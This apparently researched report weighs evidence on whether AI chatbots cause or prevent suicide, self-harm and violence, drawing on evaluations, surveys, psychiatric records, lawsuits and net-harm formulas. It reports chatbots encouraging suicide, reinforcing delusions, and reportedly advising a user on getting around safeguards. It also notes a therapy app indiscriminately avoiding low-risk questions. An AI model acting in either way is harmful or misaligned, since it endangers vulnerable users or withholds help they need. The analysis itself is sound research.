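Even this comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4o. The excerpts come mostly from conversations that went wrong with GPT-4o, and another model might have gone wrong in different conversations. The researchers could reduce this problem by choosing excerpts based on what the user wrote, without looking at the chatbot's replies.

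Like the 30-day test with a fixed script, a replay can't show whether a better reply would have changed what the user did next. It can also put a model in a situation it would rarely reach on its own, such as continuing a chat after ten replies in which another chatbot has declared its love. Removing names may also have made the test recognizable, because the process sometimes inserted full names and professional titles that look odd in a casual chat.

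### How often the judge is right

Both studies depend on an LLM judge, so the researchers compared its labels with their own on 560 messages from the first study. The judge agreed with the majority of the human raters on 77.9% of them. Given how often each side said yes, they would have agreed on 48.9% by chance. Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, is the gap between those two figures divided by the largest gap possible:

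$$\kappa = \frac{0.779 - 0.489}{1 - 0.489} \approx 0.57$$

The unrounded value is 0.566. Agreement among the humans was only slightly higher, at 0.613, so part of the difficulty comes from the categories themselves. The judge missed only 8 messages in which the humans saw the behaviour, but flagged 116 in which they didn't. The sample overstates the false alarms because half of its messages were ones the judge had flagged.

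These figures are for Gemini, the judge in the first study. For GPT-5.1, which scored DelusionEval, kappa was 0.509 on the 16 behaviours the test uses, compared with 0.562 for Gemini. Errors of this size can't explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-9B on discouraging harm. But where a model facilitated harm in 1% or 2% of replies, a few false alarms could account for the entire figure.

### How many users show signs of suicidal planning

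Companies can avoid selecting for harm by searching a random sample of all their conversations. OpenAI's October 2025 figure of 0.15% of weekly users is the best known. Insel puts this at about 1.2 million people, and NPR's later count is higher. Each count equals 0.15% of ChatGPT's users at the time, so the increase probably reflects ChatGPT's growth rather than a new measurement.

The percentage describes a single week. Over a year, the number of people affected must be larger than 1.2 million, but it could be slightly or many times larger, depending on how often the same people return. The figure also leaves out users who only hint at a plan, and it doesn't show how ChatGPT replied or what the users did afterwards.

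Companies use automated tools for counts like this, and small errors matter a great deal when the behaviour is rare. If a tool wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless users, the false alarms alone would come to 0.1% of users, or two-thirds of OpenAI's figure. A tool that doesn't recognise euphemisms will also miss people in danger, which makes the count too low. Because of these errors, Moore and colleagues recommend treating such percentages as uncertain and checking them by hand with published methods.

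Anthropic classed 2.9% of conversations with Claude as "affective", which includes emotional support, advice and companionship. This figure can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.15% because it is a percentage of conversations, not of users, and most of those conversations have nothing to do with suicide.

Survey results are much more positive than the 19 logs. Insel cites a RAND study in which 13.1% of young people had used a chatbot for mental health advice, and 92.7% of those users found the advice somewhat or very helpful. The 19 users are unusual, but satisfaction isn't a measure of safety either. In the sycophancy experiments, people gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to apologise.

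### 20,000 conversations with a therapy app

The most detailed study of replies to ordinary users examines Ash, a therapy chatbot made by Slingshot AI. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) randomly sampled 20,000 conversations, half from September 2025 and half from December, from users who had agreed to share their data for research.

Ash has two layers of protection. The chatbot itself can give the user crisis resources such as the 988 number, and a separate classifier reads the user's messages and displays a banner with crisis resources if it confirms a risk of suicide. The researchers looked for conversations about suicide or self-injury in which both layers had failed:

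1. An LLM judge read each conversation four times and flagged 800 of the 20,000.
2. The classifier had already detected 456 of the 800, so the researchers counted those as handled.
3. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 80 of them.
4. In 77 of the 80, the chatbot had given crisis resources. In the other three, all of which concerned self-injury and not suicide, it hadn't.

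Stamatis and colleagues report this as a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 out of 800. But the 800 include 264 false alarms, conversations in which the clinicians found no risk, and including them makes the failure rate look lower.

| Out of | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| All 20,000 conversations | 0.015% |
| The 800 that the judge flagged | 0.38% |
| Roughly 200 conversations that were really about suicide or self-injury | 1.5% |
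| The 80 confirmed conversations that the classifier had missed | 3.75% |

The estimate of 200 comes from a second check. When the study first came out, Insel noted that nobody knew how many cases the judge had missed. The researchers have since had clinicians read 600 random conversations without knowing what the judge or classifier had decided. Six of the 600 (1%) were about suicide or self-injury, which would mean about 200 in the full sample. Because the estimate is based on only six cases, the true number could easily be half or twice that.

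Ash gave crisis resources in all six. The researchers calculate from this, with 95% confidence, that failures occur in at most 0.5% of all conversations. They use the rule of three, under which something that never happens in *n* independent tries probably has a true rate below 3/*n*, in this case 3/600.

Only about 1% of the conversations involved any risk, so an overall failure rate at the 0.5% limit would mean failure in about half of those. For the six at-risk conversations alone, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 0% to 46%. The flagged conversations suggest that the real rate is far lower, but only if the judge missed few cases. Although the judge caught all six, that sample is so small that the judge could still miss almost half of such cases in general.

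Some of the conversations would be hard for any automated tool to classify. One user had invented a code in which shapes stood for suicidal thoughts or self-harm scars and colours for the level of danger. The classifier missed later messages that used only the code, but the chatbot still interpreted the code correctly and gave crisis resources.

The study counts a conversation as a success if the user received crisis resources, whether or not they used them and whatever else the chatbot wrote. In one of the three conversations it counted as failures, Ash talked with a user about an urge to self-harm without giving any resources, and the user later wrote that the urge had gone away after the conversation. That message is closer to evidence of dissuasion than a phone number on the screen, though it doesn't prove that Ash helped. Moore and colleagues also raise doubts about referrals, because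 many of their 19 users went through repeated crises while talking to a chatbot. They suggest that crisis workers could review flagged chats and join the conversation directly.

The researchers also compared Ash with six general-purpose models on published test questions. On CCDH's prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, Ash gave potentially harmful answers 6.2% of the time, compared with 17% to 52% for the others. But it also answered low-risk questions less directly. When asked for the best online resources for someone who has had suicidal thoughts, Ash answered directly in 25% of attempts, while the other models did so in 74% to 100%. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that this could be indiscriminate avoidance.

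### What outsiders can check

Four of the six people who wrote the Ash study work for Slingshot AI, and the company partly funds the research of a fifth. The study reports its three failures, but the transcripts are confidential, so nobody outside the project can check whether the clinicians were too strict or too lenient. Outsiders can rerun the published test questions on the general-purpose models and redo the arithmetic, as in the table of denominators above.

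OpenAI's 0.15% figure is harder to check. An outsider would need a random sample of conversations, including ones OpenAI's tool didn't flag, to estimate how many people it misses and how many it flags by mistake. The sample would also show how ChatGPT replied to the people at risk, which can't be learned from the percentage.

The two studies of the 19 users are more open, although they have the least representative sample. Moore and colleagues have published their codes and the software that applies them, and DelusionEval offers its anonymised excerpts to researchers who sign a data use agreement. The full logs and the longer histories behind the 41.1% figure remain private because the researchers couldn't reliably remove personal details from so much text. OpenAI and Google, whose models the test covers, helped fund both studies.

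Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harm with independent researchers, along with worrying conversations that ended without known harm. They also want companies to publish their safety experiments whatever the results. The conversations that ended without known harm may be the most useful part, because researchers need both kinds of record to check whether chatbots replied differently to the people who came to harm.

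## Users' accounts, court cases and incident records

Evidence that a chatbot has helped someone in danger comes almost entirely from that person's own account, while evidence of harm comes more often from relatives, lawyers, doctors and journalists. Neither set of accounts is representative of users, and their errors don't all bias the evidence in the same direction.

### People who say a chatbot helped

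Ajmani and colleagues collected their 53 accounts in May and June 2025 through the charity Mental Health America. Respondents received $50 for writing about the most memorable time they had turned to AI in a mental health crisis.

In 40% of the accounts, the crisis began with trouble with another person, sometimes the person the respondent would normally have turned to. One respondent's only support was a boyfriend, and the trouble was with him. That helps explain why so many feared being judged or being a burden, and why 44% used the chatbot mainly to vent while only 19% asked it for advice. Some of the people who said they had no one available had a therapist who wasn't available at that hour.

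Most respondents described doing something constructive afterwards. One called the chatbot a "life-saving bridge" because it calmed them enough to phone their regular therapist in the morning. The 16% who went to sleep may also have benefited more than it seems, since Ajmani and colleagues cite research showing that suicide attempts peak between midnight and 3 a.m. But people in distress also fall asleep without a chatbot, and most of those who slept may never have been close to an attempt, since few respondents described active suicidal ideation.

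The survey probably makes chatbots look better than they are. People who gave up on chatbots after one bad reply had little reason to answer it, and anyone who died could not have answered. To protect respondents' privacy, the researchers also didn't ask for transcripts, so they couldn't check what the chatbots had written.

An older and larger survey has the same problem. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 student users of the companion app Replika. Three percent, or about 30 people, reported that Replika had halted their suicidal ideation. This was an early sign that some users credit a chatbot with keeping them safe, but that version of Replika ran on GPT-3, which is several generations out of date. The survey also covered only people who used the app, and saying that Replika halted suicidal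 thoughts is a much weaker claim than saying it prevented a death.

The 3% is compatible with the poor results Liao and colleagues got when they tested Replika with simulated users in 2026, because an app can comfort many lonely students and still reply terribly to the few who tell it about a plan.

### What psychiatric records contain

Medical records don't depend on patients volunteering for a survey. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, psychiatrists at Aarhus University in Denmark, searched the notes of about 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. They found 181 such notes and judged that chatbot use appeared to have worsened the symptoms of dozens of patients, according to Futurism. Petrova (2026) reports that in some cases the chatbot had reinforced false beliefs, encouraged self-harm or made an eating disorder worse.

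The notes capture very little of the patients' chatbot use. Even if each of the 181 notes came from a different patient, they would cover only 0.3% of the 54,000 patients. Surveys cited in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* suggest that 25% to 50% of people use chatbots for their mental health. The figures aren't directly comparable, because those surveys covered the general public or existing chatbot users, and the Danish records begin before ChatGPT's release. But the gap is so large that most conversations must have gone unrecorded.

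Østergaard says in Aarhus University's *New research* that the cases are only "the tip of the iceberg". Psychiatrists' notes probably do miss much of the harm, but they may miss even more of the benefit, because a psychiatrist has good reason to note that a chatbot agreed with a patient's delusion and much less reason to note that it kept a patient company. The researchers found some patients using chatbots in ways that might be constructive, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely, but they were looking for harm. The study therefore can't show whether chatbots harm more psychiatric patients than they help.

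It also can't show that chatbots made the patients worse, as the researchers emphasise. Someone becoming manic may stay up all night talking to a chatbot because of the mania. The notes would then show heavy chatbot use followed by a crisis, even if the chatbot had made no difference.

Other people's summaries of the study can leave out this caution. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that collects reports of AI incidents. Its record of the Danish study, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), classes it as an incident on the grounds that chatbot use "has directly led to" worse mental health and even suicides. Anyone who counts such records as confirmed cases is relying on a causal claim that the researchers didn't make.

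Doctors who know a patient well can weigh the chatbot against other causes. In the case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians considered the chatbot one of several factors that affected the patient's behaviour and treatment, but not the primary cause of the psychosis. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, concludes that reports like this can suggest how a chatbot might worsen psychosis but can't establish that it does.

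Reviews don't remove the bias if they collect only one kind of result. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* narrowed 3,137 articles to 119 and included only articles that focused on harm. The review is a useful catalogue of what can go wrong, but the number of articles doesn't measure how often those harms occur.

### Lawsuits over suicides and delusions

The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. In their complaint, mentioned earlier, they allege that ChatGPT helped him draft a suicide note and encouraged him not to seek help. They argue that ChatGPT is a defective product, a claim that doesn't require them to prove OpenAI was careless.

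Many similar suits followed. On 7 November 2025, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025) listed 13 product liability suits, eight against OpenAI and five against Character.AI and Google. In February 2026 a California court brought together 12 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', so that one judge could handle them. By December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

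Some of the lawsuits over ChatGPT do not involve a death. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) quotes a motion describing eight of the original cases. Five of them concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) reports a later case, in which a man with bipolar disorder who survived a suicide attempt alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking.

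Some of the alleged replies would count as encouragement under any definition. Zane Shamblin, 23, told ChatGPT at about four in the morning that it was time to end his life. According to the complaint, quoted in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), ChatGPT answered with a farewell that praised him and told him to rest easy. If the quotation is accurate and complete, the reply was indefensible. We can't tell from the transcript whether he would have lived if ChatGPT had pleaded with him.

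Other complaints allege a slower process. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026. His father's suit alleges that after Mathias mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor, raised existential ideas unprompted and later romanticised the deaths of ancient Stoics. It also alleges that ChatGPT helped him schedule social media posts to appear after his death. A test that scored each reply separately might miss most of this.

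Complaints also quote chat logs selectively. Lawyers choose the passages that help their client, and a company defending itself will do the same. In Sophie Rottenberg's log, ChatGPT recommended professional help and a safety plan, but it also granted a request for a suicide note. Readers who saw only one of these passages would think it had responded well or badly depending on which one they saw.

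### What the companies and courts have said

The table sets out the main allegations against OpenAI, the replies it has made in court, and the rulings so far.

| Case | Allegation | OpenAI's reply | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 coordinated suits in San Francisco | ChatGPT endorsed suicidal thoughts, gave information about self-harm or reinforced delusions | ChatGPT is a service, so product liability law doesn't apply | One judge will handle the cases together |
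| Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself | ChatGPT fed his delusions in the weeks before | The family has a separate suit in state court, so the federal one should end | The federal suit can continue |
| Shooting at Florida State University, April 2025 | ChatGPT encouraged the gunman | OpenAI couldn't have known his plans and had no duty to warn | None reported |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting, February 2026 | OpenAI knew that the user was dangerous and didn't tell the police | Courts in British Columbia should hear the case | OpenAI can't keep the chat logs secret |

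The entries for the San Francisco cases draw on The San Francisco Focal and National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Soelberg and Florida State entries draw on The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* and Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

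None of these rulings decides whether ChatGPT caused a death. The judge in the Soelberg case, for example, rejected an argument about duplicate lawsuits and didn't rule on how the delusions were related to ChatGPT. OpenAI's replies in the table are also mostly legal arguments, and a court could accept that ChatGPT is a service without deciding that it is safe.

The father of Jonathan Gavalas is suing Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot manipulated his son into suicide. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, this may be the first wrongful death suit over Gemini, and Google had already settled suits over Character.AI. Megan Garcia brought the best known of these in 2024 after her 14-year-old son's suicide, and the parties announced a settlement in January 2026. A settlement means that no jury will examine the evidence, and it isn't an admission that the chatbot caused the death.

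Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that these eight suits mainly accuse the company of falsely claiming its products were safe. The harms they list include promoting, assisting with or failing to discourage suicide and violence. A state could probably win by showing that OpenAI misled parents, without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

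Even a verdict for the Raines would be limited evidence, because a civil jury in the United States decides what is more likely than not in one case, after hearing from two sides that each want to win. Researchers may learn more from the documents that the companies have to hand over than from the verdicts, because the documents could include full conversations and internal safety records that nobody outside the companies has seen.

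The growing number of lawsuits is weak evidence that chatbots are becoming more dangerous. Families learn from the news that they can sue, the same few law firms file many of the cases, and chatbots have far more users than they did two years ago. A single event can also lead to dozens of suits, as the shooting in Tumbler Ridge did.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at a school before killing herself. In June 2025, OpenAI had flagged her conversations about gun violence. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company has admitted it found her use of ChatGPT concerning enough to ban her account. OpenAI didn't alert the police, and she opened a second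 account.

Those facts are largely undisputed, but what happened inside OpenAI is not settled. British Columbia sued the company in September 2026, alleging that members of the safety team had recommended contacting the police and that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them. The province bases these allegations on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Victims, relatives and witnesses have filed another 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*.

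Unlike the plaintiffs in the Raine case, these plaintiffs blame OpenAI more for failing to report Van Rootselaar's conversations than for anything ChatGPT wrote. If she had never used a chatbot, there would have been no conversations to report, so this failure alone left her victims no worse off than they would have been without ChatGPT. It was a missed chance to prevent harm, which lowers the benefit of chatbots in a calculation of their net effect but doesn't add to the harm they cause. OpenAI may still have had a duty to act, since most people would blame a neighbour who overheard a murder plot and stayed quiet, even though the neighbour didn't cause the murder.

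This changes if ChatGPT also helped her. The magazine Mother Jones reported in September that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on how to get around its safeguards to obtain information about violent scenarios, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*. That would be assistance, though she might have been able to carry out the attack without it. The logs should at least show what she asked for and what she received.

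The ban, a kind of refusal, didn't keep her away from ChatGPT for long. It is uncertain whether a call to the police would have worked. In the Sona study, officers visited someone who had disclosed a concrete plan for suicide, and the person denied it. But a report in June would have given the authorities months to look into a teenager's state of mind and access to guns, much more time than most warnings allow.

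The decision may have been harder than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI would have needed to pick this account out from all the others it had flagged for talk of violence. Outsiders don't know how many there were or how many of those users ever hurt anyone, so they can't work out how many innocent people the police would have visited for each attack they prevented. Still, OpenAI's defence in the Florida State case was that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned, and that is harder to argue about someone it had already banned.

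### Why prevented harm is harder to see

A suicide that a chatbot prevents is likely to leave less evidence than a death that follows a chatbot conversation. After a death, there may be a transcript, grieving relatives, a police file and eventually a lawsuit. The only public trace of a prevented suicide may be an anonymous story like that of the engineer whom Freedenthal describes, and nobody can confirm that she would have died without ChatGPT.

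The difference is greater still for violence. People sometimes report in surveys that a chatbot stopped them from killing themselves. But a man who decides against attacking his neighbour after talking to a chatbot can't report it without admitting that he had planned to, and the neighbour never learns of the plan. None of the surveys described here asked about such plans, so we can't tell whether this benefit is zero, substantial or somewhere in between.

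A simple formula shows how misleading a comparison of public cases can be. Let *C* be the number of deaths that chatbots cause and *P* the number they prevent. Let *c* and *p* be the chances that a death of each kind becomes public. Then

$$\frac{\text{public deaths}}{\text{public rescues}} = \frac{C \times c}{P \times p}$$

Suppose the public knows of 20 deaths caused by chatbots and one rescue. If one in five of these deaths becomes public, there were 100 of them. If one in 1,000 rescues becomes public, there were 1,000 rescues, ten times the number of deaths. But if one in five rescues becomes public, there were only five, one-twentieth the number of deaths. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real values of *c* and *p*, so the public cases can't even show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

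The formula also assumes that relatives and survivors are right about the cause, but both are likely to make mistakes. Relatives may blame a chatbot for a death that would have happened anyway. Survivors may credit a chatbot with saving them when they would have lived without it. The same is probably true of many 988 callers who said that the line had stopped them from killing themselves. A survey can collect accounts from dozens of grateful users at once, so surveys can overcount prevented deaths even though the news almost never reports them.

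Many of the deaths that chatbots do cause must go unnoticed too. Habib's family saw no danger in ChatGPT while Mathias was alive. After he died, Lebanese security forces examined his devices, and the family went three months without information before a connection to American lawyers led to a lawsuit. A family that can't unlock a phone, doesn't think to check a chatbot or has no access to a lawyer may never find out. Rottenberg's mother could read what her daughter had written to ChatGPT. If Rottenberg had deleted the log, it might have looked as if a chatbot played no part in her death. If she had lived, she might have remembered ChatGPT for telling her to get help.

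## Estimating the net effect from the numbers now available

Public cases can't show whether chatbots cause more deaths than they prevent, because nobody knows what fraction of the deaths caused or prevented becomes public. Researchers could instead start with everyone who tells a chatbot about a harmful plan and estimate how much harm the replies cause or prevent, but they have only some of the numbers this requires.

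### The formula

Let *N* be the number of at-risk conversations. In a share *e* of them the chatbot encourages the plan, which raises the chance of harm by *a*. In a share *d* it dissuades the user, which lowers the chance of harm by *b*. If both changes are relative to the comparator, then

$$\text{Net harm} = N(ea - db)$$

A negative net effect means that chatbots prevent more harm than they cause. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot has a million at-risk conversations, encourages the plan in 2% of them and dissuades the user in 80%. If an encouraging reply adds 1 death per 1,000 conversations and a dissuading reply prevents 1 per 10,000, the chatbot causes 20 deaths and prevents 80. If a dissuading reply prevents only 1 death per 100,000, the chatbot still causes 20 but prevents 8. The transcripts could be identical in both cases, so reading them more carefully wouldn't show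 whether the chatbot prevents more deaths than it causes.

The formula leaves out replies that neither encourage nor dissuade, on the assumption that they make no difference. It also treats every harm as equal and every conversation as separate. Someone who has 50 at-risk conversations in a year can't die 50 times, and the fiftieth plea to stay alive probably does less than the first. It is safer to count people and add up their individual risks over a year:

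$$\text{Net harm} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,(e_i a_i - d_i b_i)$$

Here *N* is the number of people, and *e* and *d* are the chances that a person's conversations, taken together, encourage or dissuade them. The weight *s* is the severity of the harm, which might be 1 for a suicide, less for an injury that heals, and more than 1 for an attack that could kill several people.

The subscripts matter because the people who get the worst replies may also be the ones those replies endanger most. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 US adults with recent mental health problems who had used a chatbot for emotional support. They asked whether a chatbot had ever encouraged or normalised a harmful behaviour, discouraged the person from talking to others, or reinforced an unrealistic belief. Of those with no active suicidal thoughts in the past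 year, 44% reported at least one of these, compared with 67% of those with such thoughts and 90% of the 21 people who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital. People with and without suicidal ideation reported similar benefits, and heavier users didn't report more of the harmful chatbot behaviour.

These are people's memories of a whole year, and one mild instance was enough to count. People in a worse state may also steer conversations toward darker topics, or interpret the same reply differently. But if the pattern is real, average rates understate the harm. Suppose one user in ten is at high risk, and encouragement kills 1 in 100 high-risk users who receive it and 1 in 10,000 other users who receive it. If 2% of each group receives encouragement, about 22 people die per million users. If the same number of users receive encouragement but all of them are high-risk, 200 die, although the overall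 rate is still 2%.

### Which terms anyone has measured

There are rough figures for *N*. One is the estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also estimates that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which was roughly 560,000 people a week at the time. Some of these people are also included in the 0.15%. The post gives no number for users planning violence.

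The evidence on *e* and *d* comes mainly from tests and from logs that people shared because something had gone wrong. The study of the therapy app Ash drew a random sample of real conversations, but it recorded whether users received crisis resources, not whether the chatbot argued for or against a plan.

Nobody has measured *a* or *b* for suicide or violence, which would require following people after the conversation. The closest evidence is users' own opinion of whether AI helped them. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 107 people said staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges was a very or extremely important goal, and 65 of them said AI helped them achieve it often or almost every time. That suggests *b* is above zero for some people, but they can't know how they would have managed without the chatbot.

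### A published estimate for the United States

The closest published attempt at the whole calculation is by Mengesha and colleagues, who adapted methods from epidemiology. They separate the amount of harm from exposure, meaning the number of opportunities for harm, because otherwise a chatbot that is merely becoming more popular looks as if it is becoming more dangerous. They then ask in how many US conversations about suicidal ideation or self-harm a chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it. The estimate proceeds as follows:

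1. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users worldwide in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. About 18% of its users are in the United States.
2. ChatGPT received between 75% and 60% of web traffic to the main AI platforms, with its share falling over time. Scaling up to include the other platforms gives about 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
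3. Each week, 0.15% of these users have an at-risk conversation. By this arithmetic, the weekly number rises from about 51,000 to 365,000.
4. Adding up the weeks gives about 4 million at-risk conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
5. The chatbot's reply is undesired in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, in 20% during August and September, and in 8% from October. These shares are assumptions based on OpenAI's tests of successive models.
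6. Multiplying gives 2.4 million conversations with an undesired reply in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

The share of at-risk conversations that went badly therefore fell from 60% to about 33%, while the total number of at-risk conversations rose by two-thirds. Mengesha and colleagues call this combination of growing exposure and less harm per exposure "mitigating". If harm per exposure rose and exposure did not fall, they would call the result "escalating".

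To express their uncertainty, they let each harm estimate vary by a factor of about two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then drew random combinations. The resulting weights are 58.6% for mitigating, 9.8% for escalating and 31.6% for unclassifiable. The unclassifiable weight is large mainly because an extra step discounts results whose direction is uncertain. Without that step, the same inputs give about 82% for mitigating and 14% for escalating.

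The paper also inverts a fraction. It gives the change in harm per exposure as 3/1.7 = 0.55, but 3/1.7 is about 1.8. Dividing the growth in harm (1.7) by the growth in exposure (3) gives roughly the reported 0.55, so the conclusion doesn't change.

### How far to trust the totals

The 4 million and 12 million figures are closer to counts of user-weeks than of conversations. OpenAI counted people who had at least one such conversation in a given week, so someone who talks about suicide every night for ten weeks adds ten to the total, not 70. The number of different people is smaller, and nobody has published it.

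The estimate of 243 million weekly users is also too high if it is meant to count people. Elsewhere in the same paper, Mengesha and colleagues put the number of US adults who use the internet at 249 million. It isn't plausible that almost as many Americans used a chatbot every week, even including teenagers. Scaling up by web traffic double-counts anyone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini.

These errors affect the totals more than the trend. If the 0.15% is too high by the same proportion in both years, comparing the years cancels out the error, as Mengesha and colleagues point out. The assumed shares of undesired replies are a bigger problem, because the fall from 60% to 33% depends almost entirely on them.

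OpenAI chose its test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The rates also depend on the test. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 failed in 23% and the October version in 9%. In the "self-harm/intent" category of OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the same two versions failed in about 13% and 7% of cases.

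The assumed improvement from 60% to 8% may be too large as well. When clinicians compared the two models directly, they found 52% fewer undesired answers from the October version than from GPT-4o. If the October rate was 8%, GPT-4o's rate would then be about 17%, and the total for 2024 would be around 0.7 million instead of 2.4 million. The clinicians rated a different set of conversations, so this isn't a better estimate, but it shows that the uncertainty is larger than a factor of two.

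Comparing whole years also hides changes within each year. Under the paper's assumptions, and if user counts changed linearly between the known values, undesired replies rose from about 130,000 a month in January 2024 to around 600,000 in July 2025, then fell to about 125,000 by December. The annual total rose, but the monthly number was slightly lower at the end of 2025 than at the start of 2024. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses reversals like this.

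Even an accurate total wouldn't be a count of encouraging replies, because OpenAI's undesired replies are those that don't fully comply with its guidelines, which might include a kind reply that left out a helpline. The 4 million could include many encouraging replies or hardly any. Mengesha and colleagues write that full analyses must subtract the harm that AI prevents, which their estimate doesn't attempt. Their estimate gives a rough *N* and a rough upper limit for *e*, but it doesn't provide *a*, *b* or most of what we would want to know about *d*.

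### Counts from incident databases

Mengesha and colleagues also searched two public databases to get a minimum count. The AI Incident Database, which collects news stories and other reports from contributors, had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The OECD's monitor, which finds news stories automatically, had eight for 2024 and 77 for 2025.

Most of this growth comes from duplicates and general articles rather than new victims. After the researchers removed these from the OECD entries, one individual case remained in 2024 and three in 2025, which they counted as four instances of harm. The monitor only groups stories published within four days of one another, so a lawsuit filed months after a death can appear as a separate incident.

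Software that read the entries in the AI Incident Database estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations for 2025, compared with two for 2024. Two general reports account for nearly all of the 2025 estimate. One is OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal ideation, which describes people at risk, not people whom a chatbot harmed. Of the 12 entries, six concern individuals and three describe safety tests with no real user to harm.

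These counts help establish that some cases exist. But neither database collects conversations after which someone decided to live, so no number of additional entries would be enough to estimate the net effect.

### The break-even point

Even without knowing *a* and *b*, we can work out how large one must be relative to the other. Chatbots do more harm than good when *ea* is greater than *db*, which means when

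$$\frac{a}{b} > \frac{d}{e}$$

In the logs that Moore and colleagues collected from 19 users, chatbots discouraged self-harm after 56.4% of suicidal messages and encouraged or facilitated it after 9.9%, a ratio of 5.7 to 1. At these rates, chatbots do net harm only if an encouraging reply raises the risk more than 5.7 times as much as a dissuading reply lowers it. For violence, the rates were 16.7% and 33.3%, so chatbots do net harm if an encouraging reply raises the risk more than half as much as a dissuading reply lowers it.

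The table adds thresholds from *DelusionEval*, which replayed many of the same conversations with other models and counted every reply in an excerpt.

| Source of the rates | Threshold for self-harm | Threshold for violence |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of 19 users, after at-risk messages | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| *DelusionEval*, original transcripts | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| *DelusionEval*, GPT-4o run again | 10 | 0.8 |
| *DelusionEval*, Grok 4.20 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
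| *DelusionEval*, Claude Opus 4.7 | No facilitation recorded | 2.7 |
| *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 | No facilitation recorded | 73 |

A higher threshold is better because an encouraging reply must then have a stronger effect before the harm outweighs the benefit. For every source in the table, the threshold is lower for violence than for self-harm.

None of these thresholds applies to ordinary users, because every conversation comes from a case of reported harm. Randomly chosen users would probably receive less encouragement, which would raise the thresholds. The sample is also small. Moore and colleagues had only 69 suicidal messages, so the 9.9% represents about seven. Even if those messages were independent of one another, the true rate among similar messages could be anywhere from about 4% to 20%. The threshold for self-harm would be 14 at the low rate and 3 at the high one. If chatbots encouraged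 violence after only 17% of messages, the figure given in one passage of the paper, the threshold for violence is 1.

The threshold of 5.7 is easier to reach than it may sound, because *b* can't exceed the risk the person already had, while *a* can. About one in 250 Americans who seriously consider suicide in a given year die by it, a risk of 0.4%. If a dissuading reply cuts that risk by a tenth, *b* is 0.04 percentage points, and an encouraging reply exceeds 5.7 times *b* if it raises the risk to a little over 0.6%. Removing the risk completely would lower it by only 0.4 points, whereas months of encouragement could in principle raise it to 20%.

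The main uncertainty is whether encouragement is ever that powerful. It would have to overcome most people's strong wish to live, and many users would ignore it or close the app. But a person at their worst moment may need very little encouragement to act, and may be talking to no one except a chatbot they have trusted for months. The experiments on conspiracy beliefs found that arguments for and against a theory had similar effects on undecided people, which would put the ratio near 1, but beliefs about the moon landing are a poor guide to how suicidal people respond.

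### How the comparator changes the sign

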